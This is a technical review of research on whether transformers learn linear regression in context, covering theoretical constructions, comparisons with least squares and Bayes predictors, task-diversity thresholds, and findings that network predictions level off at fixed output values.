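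### Which shifts the trained layer survives

One can use the closed formula to calculate what happens on unusual prompts. The table assumes long prompts in training and testing, so Γ is close to Λ.

| Change from training | Prediction of the trained layer |
|---|---|
| Coefficients of any size | Correct |
| Noisy or nonlinear outputs | Close to the best linear fit |
| Query from another distribution | Correct |
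| All context inputs multiplied by c | c² times the correct value |

If the outputs are yᵢ = w·xᵢ, the prediction is x′ᵀ Γ⁻¹ S w, where S is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the context. The prediction is correct if S cancels Γ⁻¹. Neither matrix depends on the coefficients w or the query x′, so both w and x′ can change freely. But Γ⁻¹ is stored in the weights, and it cancels S only if the context inputs have the same covariance as in training. Least squares does not have this problem because it computes the inverse of XᵀX afresh for every prompt.

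The query result requires a long context with inputs in every direction. With few examples and Λ equal to the identity, the prediction is zero for a query at right angles to all the example inputs. Garg and colleagues' network responded the same way.

Zhang and colleagues note that the failure under input scaling also appeared in those 2022 experiments, but the errors differ greatly in size. For inputs three times as large, the formula gives predictions nine times the correct value and an NMSE of 64. The 12-layer network had an error of 0.58 and an NMSE no higher than that. It evidently adapted to much of the change in scale, so it was not applying this one-layer rule.

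Zhang and colleagues proved that a single layer still fails when the input covariance varies during training, because it can store only one compromise matrix. In one case, they drew each input's variance from an exponential distribution with mean 1, with a new draw for every prompt. The trained layer multiplied each true coefficient by a third of that input's variance in the current prompt. This is correct only when the variance is 3, and on average the prediction is a third of the right value.

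They also trained GPT-2-style networks with 20 inputs. A network trained with all variances equal to 1 could handle the random variances, but it failed when they were four or nine times larger. Training on random variances improved the results, although the network still did not match least squares at nine times the scale. For both kinds of network, error spiked when test prompts were longer than any in training. The researchers suspect that the position codes are the cause, since training never adjusts the codes for positions it does not use.

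### Building regression from standard parts

Akyürek and colleagues' constructions use the full transformer architecture, with softmax attention, feed-forward networks and layer normalisation. They build regression from four operations that each fit in one layer: copying entries between positions, adding, multiplying and dividing. One theorem shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can take a gradient step on a single example, using vectors whose length is proportional to d.

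Another theorem covers the closed-form solution of ridge regression, where the hard part is the inverse (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates an inverse A⁻¹ when one more example arrives:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x xᵀA⁻¹) / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x).

The update divides only by a single number, and layer normalisation can perform that division. The theorem covers one such update, and the vectors need length proportional to d² to hold a matrix.

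Multiplication is approximate. It relies on GeLU, the smooth activation function in the feed-forward networks, which has a squared term near zero. As a result,

√(π/2) (GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b)) ≈ ab

for small a and b. For a = b = 0.1 it gives 0.0099, which is close to 0.01. For a = b = 3 it gives 0.010 when the answer should be 9. A network can shrink its numbers by a fixed factor before multiplying and enlarge the result afterwards, which moves the breakdown further out but does not remove it. So a transformer that had learned exactly this construction would still follow the regression formula only up to a certain size of input and output.

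These theorems show what is possible. As written, the gradient step takes nine sequential operations per example, so a single pass through 40 examples would need hundreds of layers, while the trained network in the same paper had 16. Later constructions are more efficient and cover more methods. Those in *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also choose between algorithms.

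### Comparing trained transformers with known algorithms

Akyürek and colleagues trained their 16-layer network on functions of 8 normally distributed inputs and measured the average squared difference between its predictions and those of several candidate methods. They also fitted a linear function to its predictions and compared the coefficients. By both measures, least squares matched the network most closely, with a difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. One gradient step, one pass of gradient descent through the examples, and ridge regression with a fixed penalty all matched it less closely.

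They then added noise to the outputs, varying its variance s² and the variance τ² of the coefficients. In each case, the network best matched ridge regression with a penalty of s²/τ², which is the Bayes predictor. So even among these methods, the one a network learns depends on its training data. Because the coefficients were always normally distributed, these experiments cannot show whether the network learned a regression algorithm or the Bayes predictor.

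Which algorithm a network most resembled also depended on its depth. Without noise, one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not close in absolute terms. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. The paper calls these algorithmic phases. There is another possible explanation for the intermediate phase. Gradient descent that stops early also shrinks the coefficients in weak directions, much as ridge regression does, so a network that took a few good steps towards least squares could look like ridge regression without computing it.

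The one departure from the regression account was that the network's predictions were not perfectly linear in the query when it had fewer examples than coefficients. They became more linear as examples were added. The average match with least squares does not show this nonlinearity, because it measures only how close the predictions are to those of least squares.

The researchers trained small models, called probes, to recover quantities from the network's internal vectors. On a problem with 4 inputs, probes could recover XᵀY (the sum of the inputs weighted by their outputs) from around layer 7, and the least squares coefficients from around layer 12. Probes did worse on a control transformer that was trained on a single fixed function and so had no need to learn from its context.

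The order matches that of a regression algorithm but does not identify which one, since gradient descent and the closed form both use XᵀY. The best probes were also nonlinear, so they may have done part of the computation themselves. Moreover, finding information with a probe does not show that the network uses it for its prediction.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning*, used the speed of convergence to tell the candidates apart. They read a prediction from each layer of a trained transformer and compared the sequence with the steps of gradient descent and of Newton's method for inverting a matrix. With S = XᵀX/n, the latter repeats

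M ← 2M − M S M,

so that M approaches S⁻¹, and predicts with the coefficients M Xᵀy/n. If M starts as a multiple of the identity, each iteration doubles the number of gradient steps to which the result is equivalent. On the opening prompt with a step size of 1, four iterations give the same answer as 16 gradient steps, 8.89, and five give the answer after 32, which is 8.996.

In the trained transformer, each middle layer advanced the prediction by about three Newton iterations. Gradient descent would have needed exponentially more steps to match this. The transformer also succeeded on inputs with very unequal variances, which slow gradient descent greatly but affect Newton's method much less. Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can carry out k Newton iterations with k layers plus a constant number of extra layers.

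These results are evidence against the idea that deep standard transformers use plain gradient descent. They fit better with GD++, which also corrects for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. They do not show that the network computes the matrix M, because other fast methods would approach least squares at a similar rate and the comparison was again between predictions.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, question whether these results carry over to language models. They object that the studies train networks directly on in-context prediction and build weights by hand that do not resemble those of language models. In LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, they found that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of the examples and perform differently across datasets.

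### Division by normalisation

Two papers from 2026 return to one-variable lines with an intercept. Write x̄ and ȳ for the means of the context inputs and outputs, V for the variance of the inputs, and C for the covariance of inputs and outputs. Least squares predicts

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(x′ − x̄).

Linear attention can compute V and C, which are sums of products, but it cannot divide. Gradient descent avoids division by repeatedly multiplying and adding. The construction in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* uses layer normalisation instead, as Akyürek and colleagues had suggested. It needs only two layers and vectors of four numbers.

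The first layer subtracts the means. The second produces a vector of the form (V, q, −q, −V), where q is C(x′ − x̄) times a tiny constant ε. These four numbers have a mean of zero and, because q is small, a standard deviation of about V/√2. Dividing by the standard deviation turns q into √2 q/V, which contains the quotient C/V. For the opening prompt, V = 0.25, C = 0.5 and x′ − x̄ = 3.5. With ε = 0.001, q is 0.00175 and becomes 0.0099 after normalisation. Dividing by √2 × 0.001 gives 7, and adding ȳ = 2 gives the correct answer, 9.

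The exact value after normalisation is √2 q/√(V² + q²), which cannot exceed √2. With ε = 0.001, the part of the prediction that depends on the slope therefore cannot exceed 1,000, whatever the examples. A smaller ε raises this limit but requires more extreme weights, and any fixed weights still have a limit. Normalisation would here both let a network compute least squares almost exactly over a wide range and put an upper limit on its outputs.

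The original construction assumes a long context because the query's own vector enters the sums and slightly distorts the means. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, removes this assumption with a mask that leaves the query out of the sums.

The evidence that training finds such a solution is mixed. The earlier paper describes ten training runs with 50 noisy examples per prompt and a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. If a network divides by V in its second normalisation, the reciprocal of the standard deviation there should rise and fall with 1/V. The correlation between the two was above 0.9 in only two of the ten runs. In the most accurate run it was 0.51, so that network probably computed the answer another way. Hagiwara reports a trained example that uses the masked construction, after allowing for different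 weights that compute the same function.

Both papers trained the networks to output the least squares answer itself. Ordinary training gives only the output at the query, and no one has tested whether that is enough to produce the same division. Unlike the GPT-2-style models at issue, the networks had linear attention and no feed-forward layers, and they normalised the attention's output before adding it to the residual stream. In the ten runs, the queries came from the same distribution as the training inputs. Distant queries and steep lines, where q is no longer small and the division begins to fail, were left for later work.

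## How the training distribution shapes the rule that is learned (2023 onward)

Least squares is a fixed formula, but the predictor with the lowest training loss depends on the functions in the training prompts. From 2023, several groups used this difference to test whether networks learn a general method for regression or the best predictor for their own training data. They changed the distribution of the coefficients, or trained networks on a list of functions short enough to memorise.

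### What the training loss fixes and what it leaves open

The Bayes predictor answers a prompt P with the mean m(P) of the missing output, given the examples. If that output has variance v(P), a network that answers M(P) has an expected squared error of

(M(P) − m(P))² + v(P).

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the average error in the same way, into a "Bayes gap", which training can reduce, and a posterior variance, which only a longer context can reduce.

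The training loss weights each prompt's gap by how often that prompt occurs. If some kind of prompt occurs once in a billion, missing the Bayes answer by 10 on every such prompt adds only 0.0000001 to the average loss, and a run of 32 million prompts will probably contain none. Training therefore pushes a network strongly towards the Bayes predictor on common prompts but barely at all on very rare ones. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) makes a similar argument for log loss, the usual loss for networks that output probabilities, and adds that the architecture determines the prediction on prompts that training cannot produce.

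A normal distribution allows coefficients of any size, but a standard normal coefficient falls outside ±10 less than once in 10²² draws. The largest of 32 million draws is typically about 5.5. A network trained on standard normal coefficients therefore gets no more practice with a slope of 10 than one trained on coefficients between −1 and 1.

The evidence is mixed on whether networks follow the Bayes formula when prompts differ from their training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, gave GPT-2-style networks functions of a kind absent from training. The networks behaved as if they were fitting a function from their training class, much as the Bayes formula would. But when Naim and colleagues trained a network on lines with inputs between 0 and 1, its accuracy fell sharply on inputs between −1 and 0. The Bayes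 formula assumes that every function is a line, so this shift in inputs would not have affected it.

### Two priors worked by hand

Consider functions f(x) = wx, with a standard normal slope w and noise of variance s² in the outputs. After one example (x, y), the Bayes predictor's slope is

ŵ = xy / (x² + s²).

The example (1, 10) implies a slope ten standard deviations from the prior mean. Without noise, ŵ is still 10, because no other slope fits the example. With s² = 0.25, ŵ is 8, and the remaining 2 is the estimated noise. More examples reduce this shrinkage, and sixteen copies of the same example give ŵ = 9.85.

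Now let w be uniform on [−1, 1], with the same noise variance of 0.25. After the example (1, y), the probability of each slope in the interval is proportional to exp(−2(y − w)²), and slopes outside it have probability zero. The prediction at x = 1 is an average of slopes between −1 and 1, so it cannot exceed 1. The table gives this prediction for each prior.

| Output y in the example | Normal prior, no noise | Normal prior, noise variance 0.25 | Uniform prior on [−1, 1], noise variance 0.25 |
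|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 0.997 |

The values in the last column level off as a memorised range of outputs would, although the predictor stores no outputs and makes the best possible use of its prior. Ideal inference under a bounded prior can therefore limit outputs. Naim and colleagues measured boundary values in networks trained on bounded coefficients. These values are weak evidence against the Bayesian account unless the limit also stays the same as the query changes, because a Bayesian limit would change with the query.

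Noiseless training with normal coefficients is a cleaner test because the Bayes predictor then reproduces every slope exactly, however large. If a network trained this way still has a ceiling on its outputs, the prior cannot be the reason. The ceiling would show that the network does not extend the Bayes formula to large outputs, though it may still have learned the prompts that training covered.

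### Priors that separate the Bayes predictor from least squares

When the coefficients are normal with equal variance and there is no noise, the Bayes predictor is least squares, so a test has to change the prior to distinguish the two. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) changed the prior in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, using 12-layer networks, 20 inputs and noiseless prompts. In one experiment, the coefficients were normal with variances proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

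A case with two coefficients, of variance 1 and 1/4, shows how minimum-norm least squares differs from the Bayes predictor. After the single example x = (1, 1), y = 1, minimum-norm least squares splits the output equally and gives w = (0.5, 0.5). The Bayes predictor minimises w₁² + 4w₂² among the coefficients that fit, which gives (0.8, 0.2), with more of the output assigned to the coefficient that varies more. For the query (1, 0), least squares predicts 0.5 and the Bayes predictor 0.8.

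Panwar and colleagues gave the network 40 queries for the same context and solved for the coefficients w implied by its predictions. These were almost identical to the Bayes coefficients for any number of examples. This is good evidence for the Bayesian account on matched prompts, because a network that ran ordinary least squares regardless of its training data would have produced different coefficients with fewer than 20 examples.

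The evidence is weaker for coefficients that are all +1 or −1. The network again needed fewer than 20 examples, and its errors resembled those of a rule that selects, from all sets of coefficients that fit the examples, the one whose largest absolute value is smallest. With 8 coefficients, its errors were also close to those of a sampled approximation of the Bayes predictor. But the exact Bayes predictor needs only one noiseless example. If x = (1, 0.5) and y = 0.5, the only possible signs are (1, −1). One example with 20 random inputs is also enough, since almost surely no two of the roughly one million sign patterns give the same output. The network's implied coefficients began to resemble +1s and −1s only after about 10 examples.

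So the network used the prior, but less fully than exact inference would. Panwar and colleagues similarly propose that some shallow networks resemble gradient descent because it may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that such small networks can compute.

### Training on a finite list of functions

Raventós and colleagues made the two candidate rules differ much more. They drew M coefficient vectors, or tasks, from a standard normal distribution in 8 dimensions, with M up to about a million, and generated every training prompt from one of these tasks. Each prompt had 16 examples, with fresh inputs and noise of variance 0.25. Their main network had 8 layers and used vectors of 128 numbers, and a standard training run used 128 million prompts.

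They compared each network with two predictors. One is the weighted average over the list introduced earlier, called the finite-list predictor. It has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so it alone minimizes the training loss. The other is ridge regression with λ = 0.25, which has the lowest possible error on new tasks drawn from the normal distribution.

With up to 2⁶ = 64 training tasks, the network matched the finite-list predictor, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression much faster than the finite-list predictor, which also approaches ridge regression as its list covers more of the task space. The network therefore became far better than the finite-list predictor on new tasks, but had a higher error on the training tasks.

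Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts per task by increasing the batch size. For lists of up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tasks, this brought the network closer to the finite-list predictor. From 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tasks upwards, it made the network more like ridge regression on both old and new tasks, even though the finite-list predictor minimises the training loss. They call this crossover the task diversity threshold. The threshold was the same when they doubled the number of training steps instead of the batch size.

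They tested two simpler explanations. One was that the network follows the finite-list predictor but remembers the tasks imprecisely. To imitate this, they replaced each task with a narrow normal distribution centred on it and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The network still outperformed the resulting predictor at moderate task diversity.

Slow memorisation of long task lists does not seem to fully explain the threshold. A smaller network, with 4 layers, had its threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and training it on eight times as many prompts did not move the threshold. With short lists, this network first approached ridge regression and then turned away from it. Each fourfold increase in the number of tasks roughly doubled the time before this turn. The pattern broke above 2¹⁰ tasks, where the network was still approaching ridge regression when training ended. This evidence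 is suggestive rather than conclusive, because no finite run can rule out a later turn.

The paper's title calls the learning above the threshold "non-Bayesian", which is correct relative to the finite list of tasks. Relative to the normal distribution from which the researchers drew the list, ridge regression is exactly the Bayes predictor. When they drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution instead, which is more sharply peaked and has heavier tails, networks above the threshold learned the best predictor for that distribution. A network trained on a diverse list therefore still acts as if it had a prior, namely the smooth distribution behind the list.

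The tasks that Raventós and colleagues call "fundamentally new" come from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) distinguishes tasks that interpolate between those seen in training from tasks outside the region that training covered. The new tasks of 2023 are mostly of the first kind. Testing a model on them, as on the unseen functions of 2022, can rule out that it memorised its training functions, but not that it learned only a bounded range of outputs.

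### Networks that generalise and then forget

Panwar and colleagues repeated the finite-list experiment and tracked the error on new tasks throughout training. With up to 8 training tasks, the network never did well on new ones, and with 16 to 64 it generalised only partly. With 2⁷ to 2¹¹, it did as well on new tasks as ridge regression at some point during training, then got worse and ended up between the two reference predictors. With 2¹² or more, the network's predictions at the end of training agreed with those of ridge regression.

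This boundary is lower than the threshold of Raventós and colleagues partly because the definitions differ. Panwar and colleagues classify a network by what it does at the end of training, whereas the earlier threshold depends on whether more data moves the network toward or away from ridge regression. A network trained on 2¹³ tasks could agree closely with ridge regression and still move away from it with further training.

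The same could be true of the network that Garg and colleagues trained on 10,000 functions (between 2¹³ and 2¹⁴), although the threshold may have been different for their larger, noiseless task.

The forgetting makes sense if the network learns the general rule and the list at different speeds. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that more diverse data slows memorisation but barely changes how long the circuit for the general rule takes to form. It also proposes that the network's internal vectors can encode only a limited number of distinct tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a related pattern in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The training loss always falls, but the loss on test prompts rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

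The measured thresholds partly support a capacity limit. The weight matrices in the layers of Raventós and colleagues' main network contain about 1.6 million weights, and those in the small network about 200,000. At the middle of each threshold range, both networks have about 68 of these weights per training task. Making the small network wider or deeper also raised its threshold. But widening the main network had no effect, so capacity probably does not set the threshold there. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate.

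### How many tasks a linear layer needs

Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, so the threshold doubled when the dimension doubled. This growth is slow compared with the number of tasks needed to cover the space densely enough for the finite-list predictor, which grows exponentially with the dimension.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a similar contrast for a single layer of linear attention. They let the dimension d, the context length and the number of tasks k grow in proportion, and the number of training prompts grow as d². With very long contexts and plenty of training prompts, the difference between the layer's error on new tasks and its error on training tasks is proportional to 1 − k/d for k < d and zero for k > d, so the transition comes at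 k = d. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with it.

In 8 dimensions this would put the transition at about 8 tasks rather than thousands. The threshold is so much lower because the layer has only about d² adjustable parameters and cannot compute the exponential weights that the finite-list predictor needs. It can specialise in the directions its training tasks span, but it cannot memorise the individual tasks, so it has little to gain from specialising once the tasks span every direction. A deep softmax network can keep memorising individual tasks well beyond that point, so its threshold must have another cause.

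Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, studied a layer that takes one preconditioned gradient step and is trained on T tasks, with one prompt per task. They proved that training brings the layer's error to within about d²/T of its minimum in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. Far fewer tasks are enough when most of the variation in the inputs lies in a few directions.

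Wu and colleagues also proved that the fully trained layer is nearly as good as the Bayes predictor if the test prompts are about as long as the training prompts and the variance of the noiseless outputs is not much larger than that of the noise. The prompts used by Raventós and colleagues don't meet the second condition, because their average output variance is 8 and their noise variance is 0.25. With 16 examples, the best single layer has an expected squared error of 2.93 beyond the noise, according to Wu and colleagues' formula, compared with 0.29 for least squares and at most 0.29 for ridge regression. One gradient step therefore cannot explain why the deep networks matched ridge regression.

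Zhang and colleagues had suspected that positional encodings cause deep networks' errors on prompts longer than any in training. Panwar and colleagues found support for this when they removed the encodings. Their networks then did much better on these longer prompts and almost the same on prompts of the usual length.

### Reading a network's beliefs from its own samples

Two models can make the same point predictions but have different distributions over the coefficient vector w, so in 2026 Aswadi and colleagues sampled from networks' implied distributions over w. They used networks that output a probability distribution for each answer. They drew a random input, sampled an answer from the network's output distribution, and appended the pair to the prompt. After repeating this many times, they fit least squares to the whole sequence to get one sample of w. Starting from an empty prompt gives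 samples from the network's implied prior, and starting from a prompt with examples gives samples from its posterior, the distribution over w after those examples.

For a network trained on 8 tasks in 8 dimensions, the implied prior was concentrated near the training tasks. After 8 examples from one of those tasks, the posterior closely matched that of the finite-list predictor. This is stronger evidence of memorised functions than a match in point predictions, because both the prior and its update agree with that predictor. As the number of tasks increased, the posterior moved towards the one that underlies ridge regression. At 32 tasks, it first approached the ridge posterior during training and later moved back towards the finite-list posterior, so the forgetting also appears in the network's posterior.

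When the 8-task network received examples from a new task, however, its posterior matched neither reference. Aswadi and colleagues cannot yet tell whether the network follows some other rule on such prompts or the sampling method is not valid there. The method assumes that the order of the generated pairs makes no difference in the long run, which training does not guarantee for unfamiliar prompts.

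The method also cannot show whether networks learn a bounded range of outputs. Aswadi and colleagues divide the outputs into a finite set of values, so no prediction can exceed the largest value, whatever the network has learned.

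## Predictions that stop at fixed values (2024)

In November 2024, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher challenged the view that transformers learn linear regression in context, using an easier task than Garg and colleagues had. The functions were lines with one input, f(x) = ax + b, so two noiseless examples determine each one. A network that had learned regression should handle such lines at any scale. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of a German conference in 2025. They report that every network failed once the correct outputs became large enough, and that just past that point the predictions levelled off at a fixed value.

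They trained more than 30 GPT-2-style networks from scratch, ranging from one layer with one attention head to 12 layers with 8 heads. For each network, the training inputs and coefficients came from the same distribution, such as the standard normal, the uniform distribution on [−1, 1] or the uniform distribution on [−5, 5]. Full prompts contained 41 pairs, as in 2022.

### Errors under the coefficient-scale shift

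In the main test, networks trained on standard normal data had to predict lines whose coefficients a and b came from a normal distribution with increasing standard deviation σ, while the inputs stayed standard normal. At each σ, the researchers drew 100 functions, with 64 sequences of 41 inputs per function, and averaged the squared error from the third prediction onwards. Least squares would have zero error at every σ in the table.

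| Network | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.1 | 5.1 | 26.9 | 153.2 |
| 2 layers, 4 heads | 0.0 | 0.9 | 7.5 | 119.4 |
| 6 layers, 4 heads | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 87.9 |
| 12 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Always answering zero | 2.2 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 199.3 |

The 12-layer network's error is about 6% of the zero score at σ = 5 and 37% at σ = 10. Increasing the network's size helps less as the shift grows. The largest network's error is about a ninth of the smallest network's at σ = 5, but about half at σ = 10. In *Two in context learning tasks with complex functions*, Naim and Asher (2025) doubled the length of the vectors, which raised the parameter count from 9.5 to 38 million, and found no significant improvement.

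Naim and colleagues also tested parts of the architecture separately. A 12-layer network without attention learned nothing from its context, as expected, since only attention moves information between positions. Networks with attention but no feed-forward layers worked reasonably well if they had at least two layers. With test inputs between −1 and 1, a network with two layers of 32 heads had an error of 0.06 at σ = 1 and 103 at σ = 10. Always predicting zero would give errors of 1.5 and 129. The network's predictions also levelled off, so a limit can arise without feed-forward layers.

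### A limit at 30

The clearest example is a 12-layer network trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5. Given examples of f(x) = 9x, it follows the line fairly well while the correct output is between −30 and 30, or up to about x = 3.3 on the positive side. Beyond that point its predictions stay at about 30, although the correct output rises to 45 at x = 5. On the negative side they stop at about −30, so the network's boundary values are about −30 and 30.

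The largest output that training could produce was also 30 (5 × 5 + 5). Outputs near 30 are rare, since a, x and b must all be near their extremes. Only about one training output in 75,000 is above 29. But training included 1.3 billion outputs, so the largest should still have been within about 0.04 of 30. The match between this maximum and the value where predictions stop led the researchers to conjecture that a network stores its extreme training outputs.

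According to Naim and colleagues, predictions stay near the limit until the correct output exceeds it by a certain amount, which differs between networks, and then become erratic. Their example is f(x) = 40x + 40. On [−5, 5], this function's outputs are between −30 and 30 for only 15% of inputs, so most of the example outputs in the context also fall outside the range of training outputs. The predictions may therefore be erratic because the network processes these examples incorrectly, rather than because the query is distant.

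Predictions also became erratic for f(x) = x when the inputs were large. The slope of this function is well within the training range, so the failure must depend on the size of the inputs or outputs rather than on the function being unfamiliar.

Naim and colleagues note that Angeliki Giannou and co-workers had already seen something like boundary values in transformers with linear attention, but had given them little importance.

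### Limits when training has no largest output

Networks trained on normally distributed data still had a limit on their outputs, although a normal distribution has no largest value. When tested on f(x) = 10x, the 12-layer network's predictions levelled off at about ±13.7 and a 6-layer network's at about ±12.

These numbers do not fit the conjecture that networks store the extreme outputs. With standard normal a, x and b, the largest of 1.3 billion training outputs should be around 20 in absolute value, about 500 should exceed 13.7, and about 3,000 should exceed 12. Both networks' predictions therefore stopped well short of values in their training data, and at different points even though the networks had the same training distribution.

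A limit set by the rarity of large outputs would fit better. Perhaps predictions level off where training examples become too scarce to affect the loss. For the network trained on normally distributed values, only about 4 in 10 million training outputs are larger than 13.7 in absolute value. For the network trained on [−5, 5], outputs become equally rare at about 29.8, which would be hard to tell from the maximum of 30 on a plot. The two values are so close because the uniform distribution ends abruptly. This is only a possible reading of two measurements, but it would explain both.

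The normal case also shows that the prior does not cause the limit, because the Bayes predictor for noiseless normal data is least squares, which does not bound its predictions. So the network departs from the Bayes predictor on outputs this large, which almost never occurred in training.

The ceiling accounts for much of the error under the coefficient-scale shift, but probably not all of it. A predictor that computed the exact line and then cut off every answer at ±13.7 would have a mean squared error of about 2 at σ = 5 and 41 at σ = 10, compared with the 12-layer network's 2.9 and 73.5. With only 100 test functions, the gap at σ = 5 could be due to chance. The gap at σ = 10 is too large for that, so the network must also make errors below the ceiling or give erratic answers beyond it.

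### Which kinds of regression the results exclude

Naim and colleagues argue that their networks do not perform linear regression. A network that did should generalise easily to larger coefficients, but their networks' errors depend on how far the correct outputs lie from most of the training data. The researchers also argue that the networks' predictions do not follow the form of the function class. A line with a nonzero slope rises or falls everywhere, so a network that had learned what lines are would not predict a flat stretch.

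This evidence rules out the possibility that the transformers compute least squares on all inputs. It also rules out ridge regression with a fixed penalty and gradient descent with a fixed number of steps, because their predictions have no upper limit either. It does not rule out a regression algorithm that works only over a limited range. Several constructions from 2022 onwards work this way, including those that multiply with GeLU or divide with layer normalisation. A network running one of them would fit lines accurately for moderate outputs but make errors on large ones.

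The argument from the class form has the same gap. A flat stretch shows that the network's predictions are not linear everywhere, but the accurate part of its predictions for 9x is a line steeper than any in training. In a footnote, the researchers connect the failure to a 2023 theoretical paper in which Asher and others argue that language models cannot learn certain properties that one counterexample refutes but no finite set of examples confirms. Being strictly increasing everywhere is such a property, but the networks did not have to establish it, since every function in the task was a line and they only had to predict the next output.

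Their third piece of evidence is that the whole prompt matters, even though two points determine a line. The networks did best with prompts as long as those in training, sorting the inputs improved accuracy, and errors grew on prompts with more than 41 pairs. This is weak evidence against regression, because least squares also uses every example, and an approximate version of it benefits from more examples even without noise. The errors on overlong prompts may come from position codes that were not trained, as Panwar and colleagues' experiments suggest.

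A small example in the paper tests accuracy within the familiar range. It uses f(x) = x with inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Given examples at 0 and 0.1, the network apparently predicts 0.10 for x = 0.2, half the correct value. With a third example it predicts 0.296 for x = 0.3, and with a fourth, 0.412 for x = 0.4. Least squares would give the exact value in all three cases. The network only approximates the line here too, although closely spaced examples are hard because small errors have a large effect on the slope.

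Naim and colleagues also point out that in this example the network does not revise its earlier predictions when further examples arrive. Any GPT-2-style transformer would behave this way whatever algorithm it used, so this is not evidence about the algorithm. Each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so later examples cannot change an earlier prediction.

A similar example counts against the idea that networks average nearby outputs. For f(x) = x with examples at 0.0144, −0.4471 and −0.6244 and a query at −0.5978, the network predicts −0.5951, while the average of the three outputs is −0.3524. The network is much more accurate than averaging here, which agrees with the nearest-neighbour comparison of 2022.

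### A slope of 9 after training on slopes up to 5

The accurate part of the response to f(x) = 9x is as informative as the flat part. No training function had a slope above 5, so at x = 3 none of them could exceed 5 × 3 + 5 = 20. The correct answer there is 27, and the network follows the correct line beyond x = 3.

The model cannot produce that answer by recalling training functions. A weighted average of lines with slopes and intercepts of at most 5 is another such line, so it also cannot exceed 20 at x = 3. The same is true of the Bayes predictor for this training distribution, because its coefficients are averages over the permitted ones. Most of the prompt is also unlike the training data, because the pair (x, 9x) does not lie on any training line when |x| is above 1.25, which is the case for three quarters of the inputs. The output is still of a size that occurs in training.

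Published averages allow a broader check. A 2026 revision of the paper by Naim and Asher, *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, gives errors for a 12-layer network trained on inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. The test coefficients are uniform on [−σ, σ], and the test inputs stay between −1 and 1. If a predictor's line is wrong by Δa in slope and Δb in intercept, its mean squared error over these inputs is (Δa)²/3 + (Δb)². A predictor that keeps both coefficients between −1 and 1 therefore cannot have an average error below

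4(σ − 1)³ / (9σ).

This bound applies to the Bayes predictor and to any average of training functions. The table compares it with the lowest possible error for a predictor whose outputs cannot exceed 2 in size, the largest output in this network's training.

| σ | Network's error | Lowest possible with outputs within ±2 | Lowest possible with coefficients within ±1 | Always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
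| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 27.1 | 26.0 | 32.4 | 44.4 |

The network's error is below the bound for limited coefficients at every σ, and at σ = 2 it is about a fifth of that bound. So the network neither averages training functions nor applies the Bayes formula for its training distribution. Its errors are much closer to the lowest that a predictor with limited outputs could achieve, but they are still about a quarter higher at σ = 3 and σ = 5, so it is not simply performing exact regression with its outputs cut off at a limit. These averages also don't show where the errors occur, because predictions that bend gradually towards a limit could have about the same average error as predictions that follow the line and stop abruptly.

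### Overfitting and the stored-projection hypothesis

Naim and colleagues give two reasons why their networks did not overfit. One is the amount of training data. They say that for a network to overfit, each parameter would have to encode sequences from more than 100 functions on average. This figure appears to count input-output pairs rather than functions, since training used 32 million functions, or about three for each of the largest network's 9.5 million parameters.

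More importantly, a network could do well on lines without storing all of them. In the task of Garg and colleagues, which has 20 coefficients, even the nearest of 32 million stored functions is a poor match. But a line has only two coefficients, so a grid of 40,000 lines, with a and b spaced 0.01 apart between −1 and 1, would contain a close match for any target. Predicting with the closest line would give a mean squared error of about 0.000011, and the network trained on that range has an error of 0.000009. The size of the training data therefore cannot rule out recall of functions in this task, although the slope of 9 does.

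Their other reason is more persuasive. Networks trained on coefficients between −1 and 1 still did reasonably well when the test coefficients were standard normal, even though this takes some functions outside the training range. The researchers estimated that share at about 20%, but about 53% of standard normal lines have at least one coefficient outside [−1, 1], which strengthens their point.

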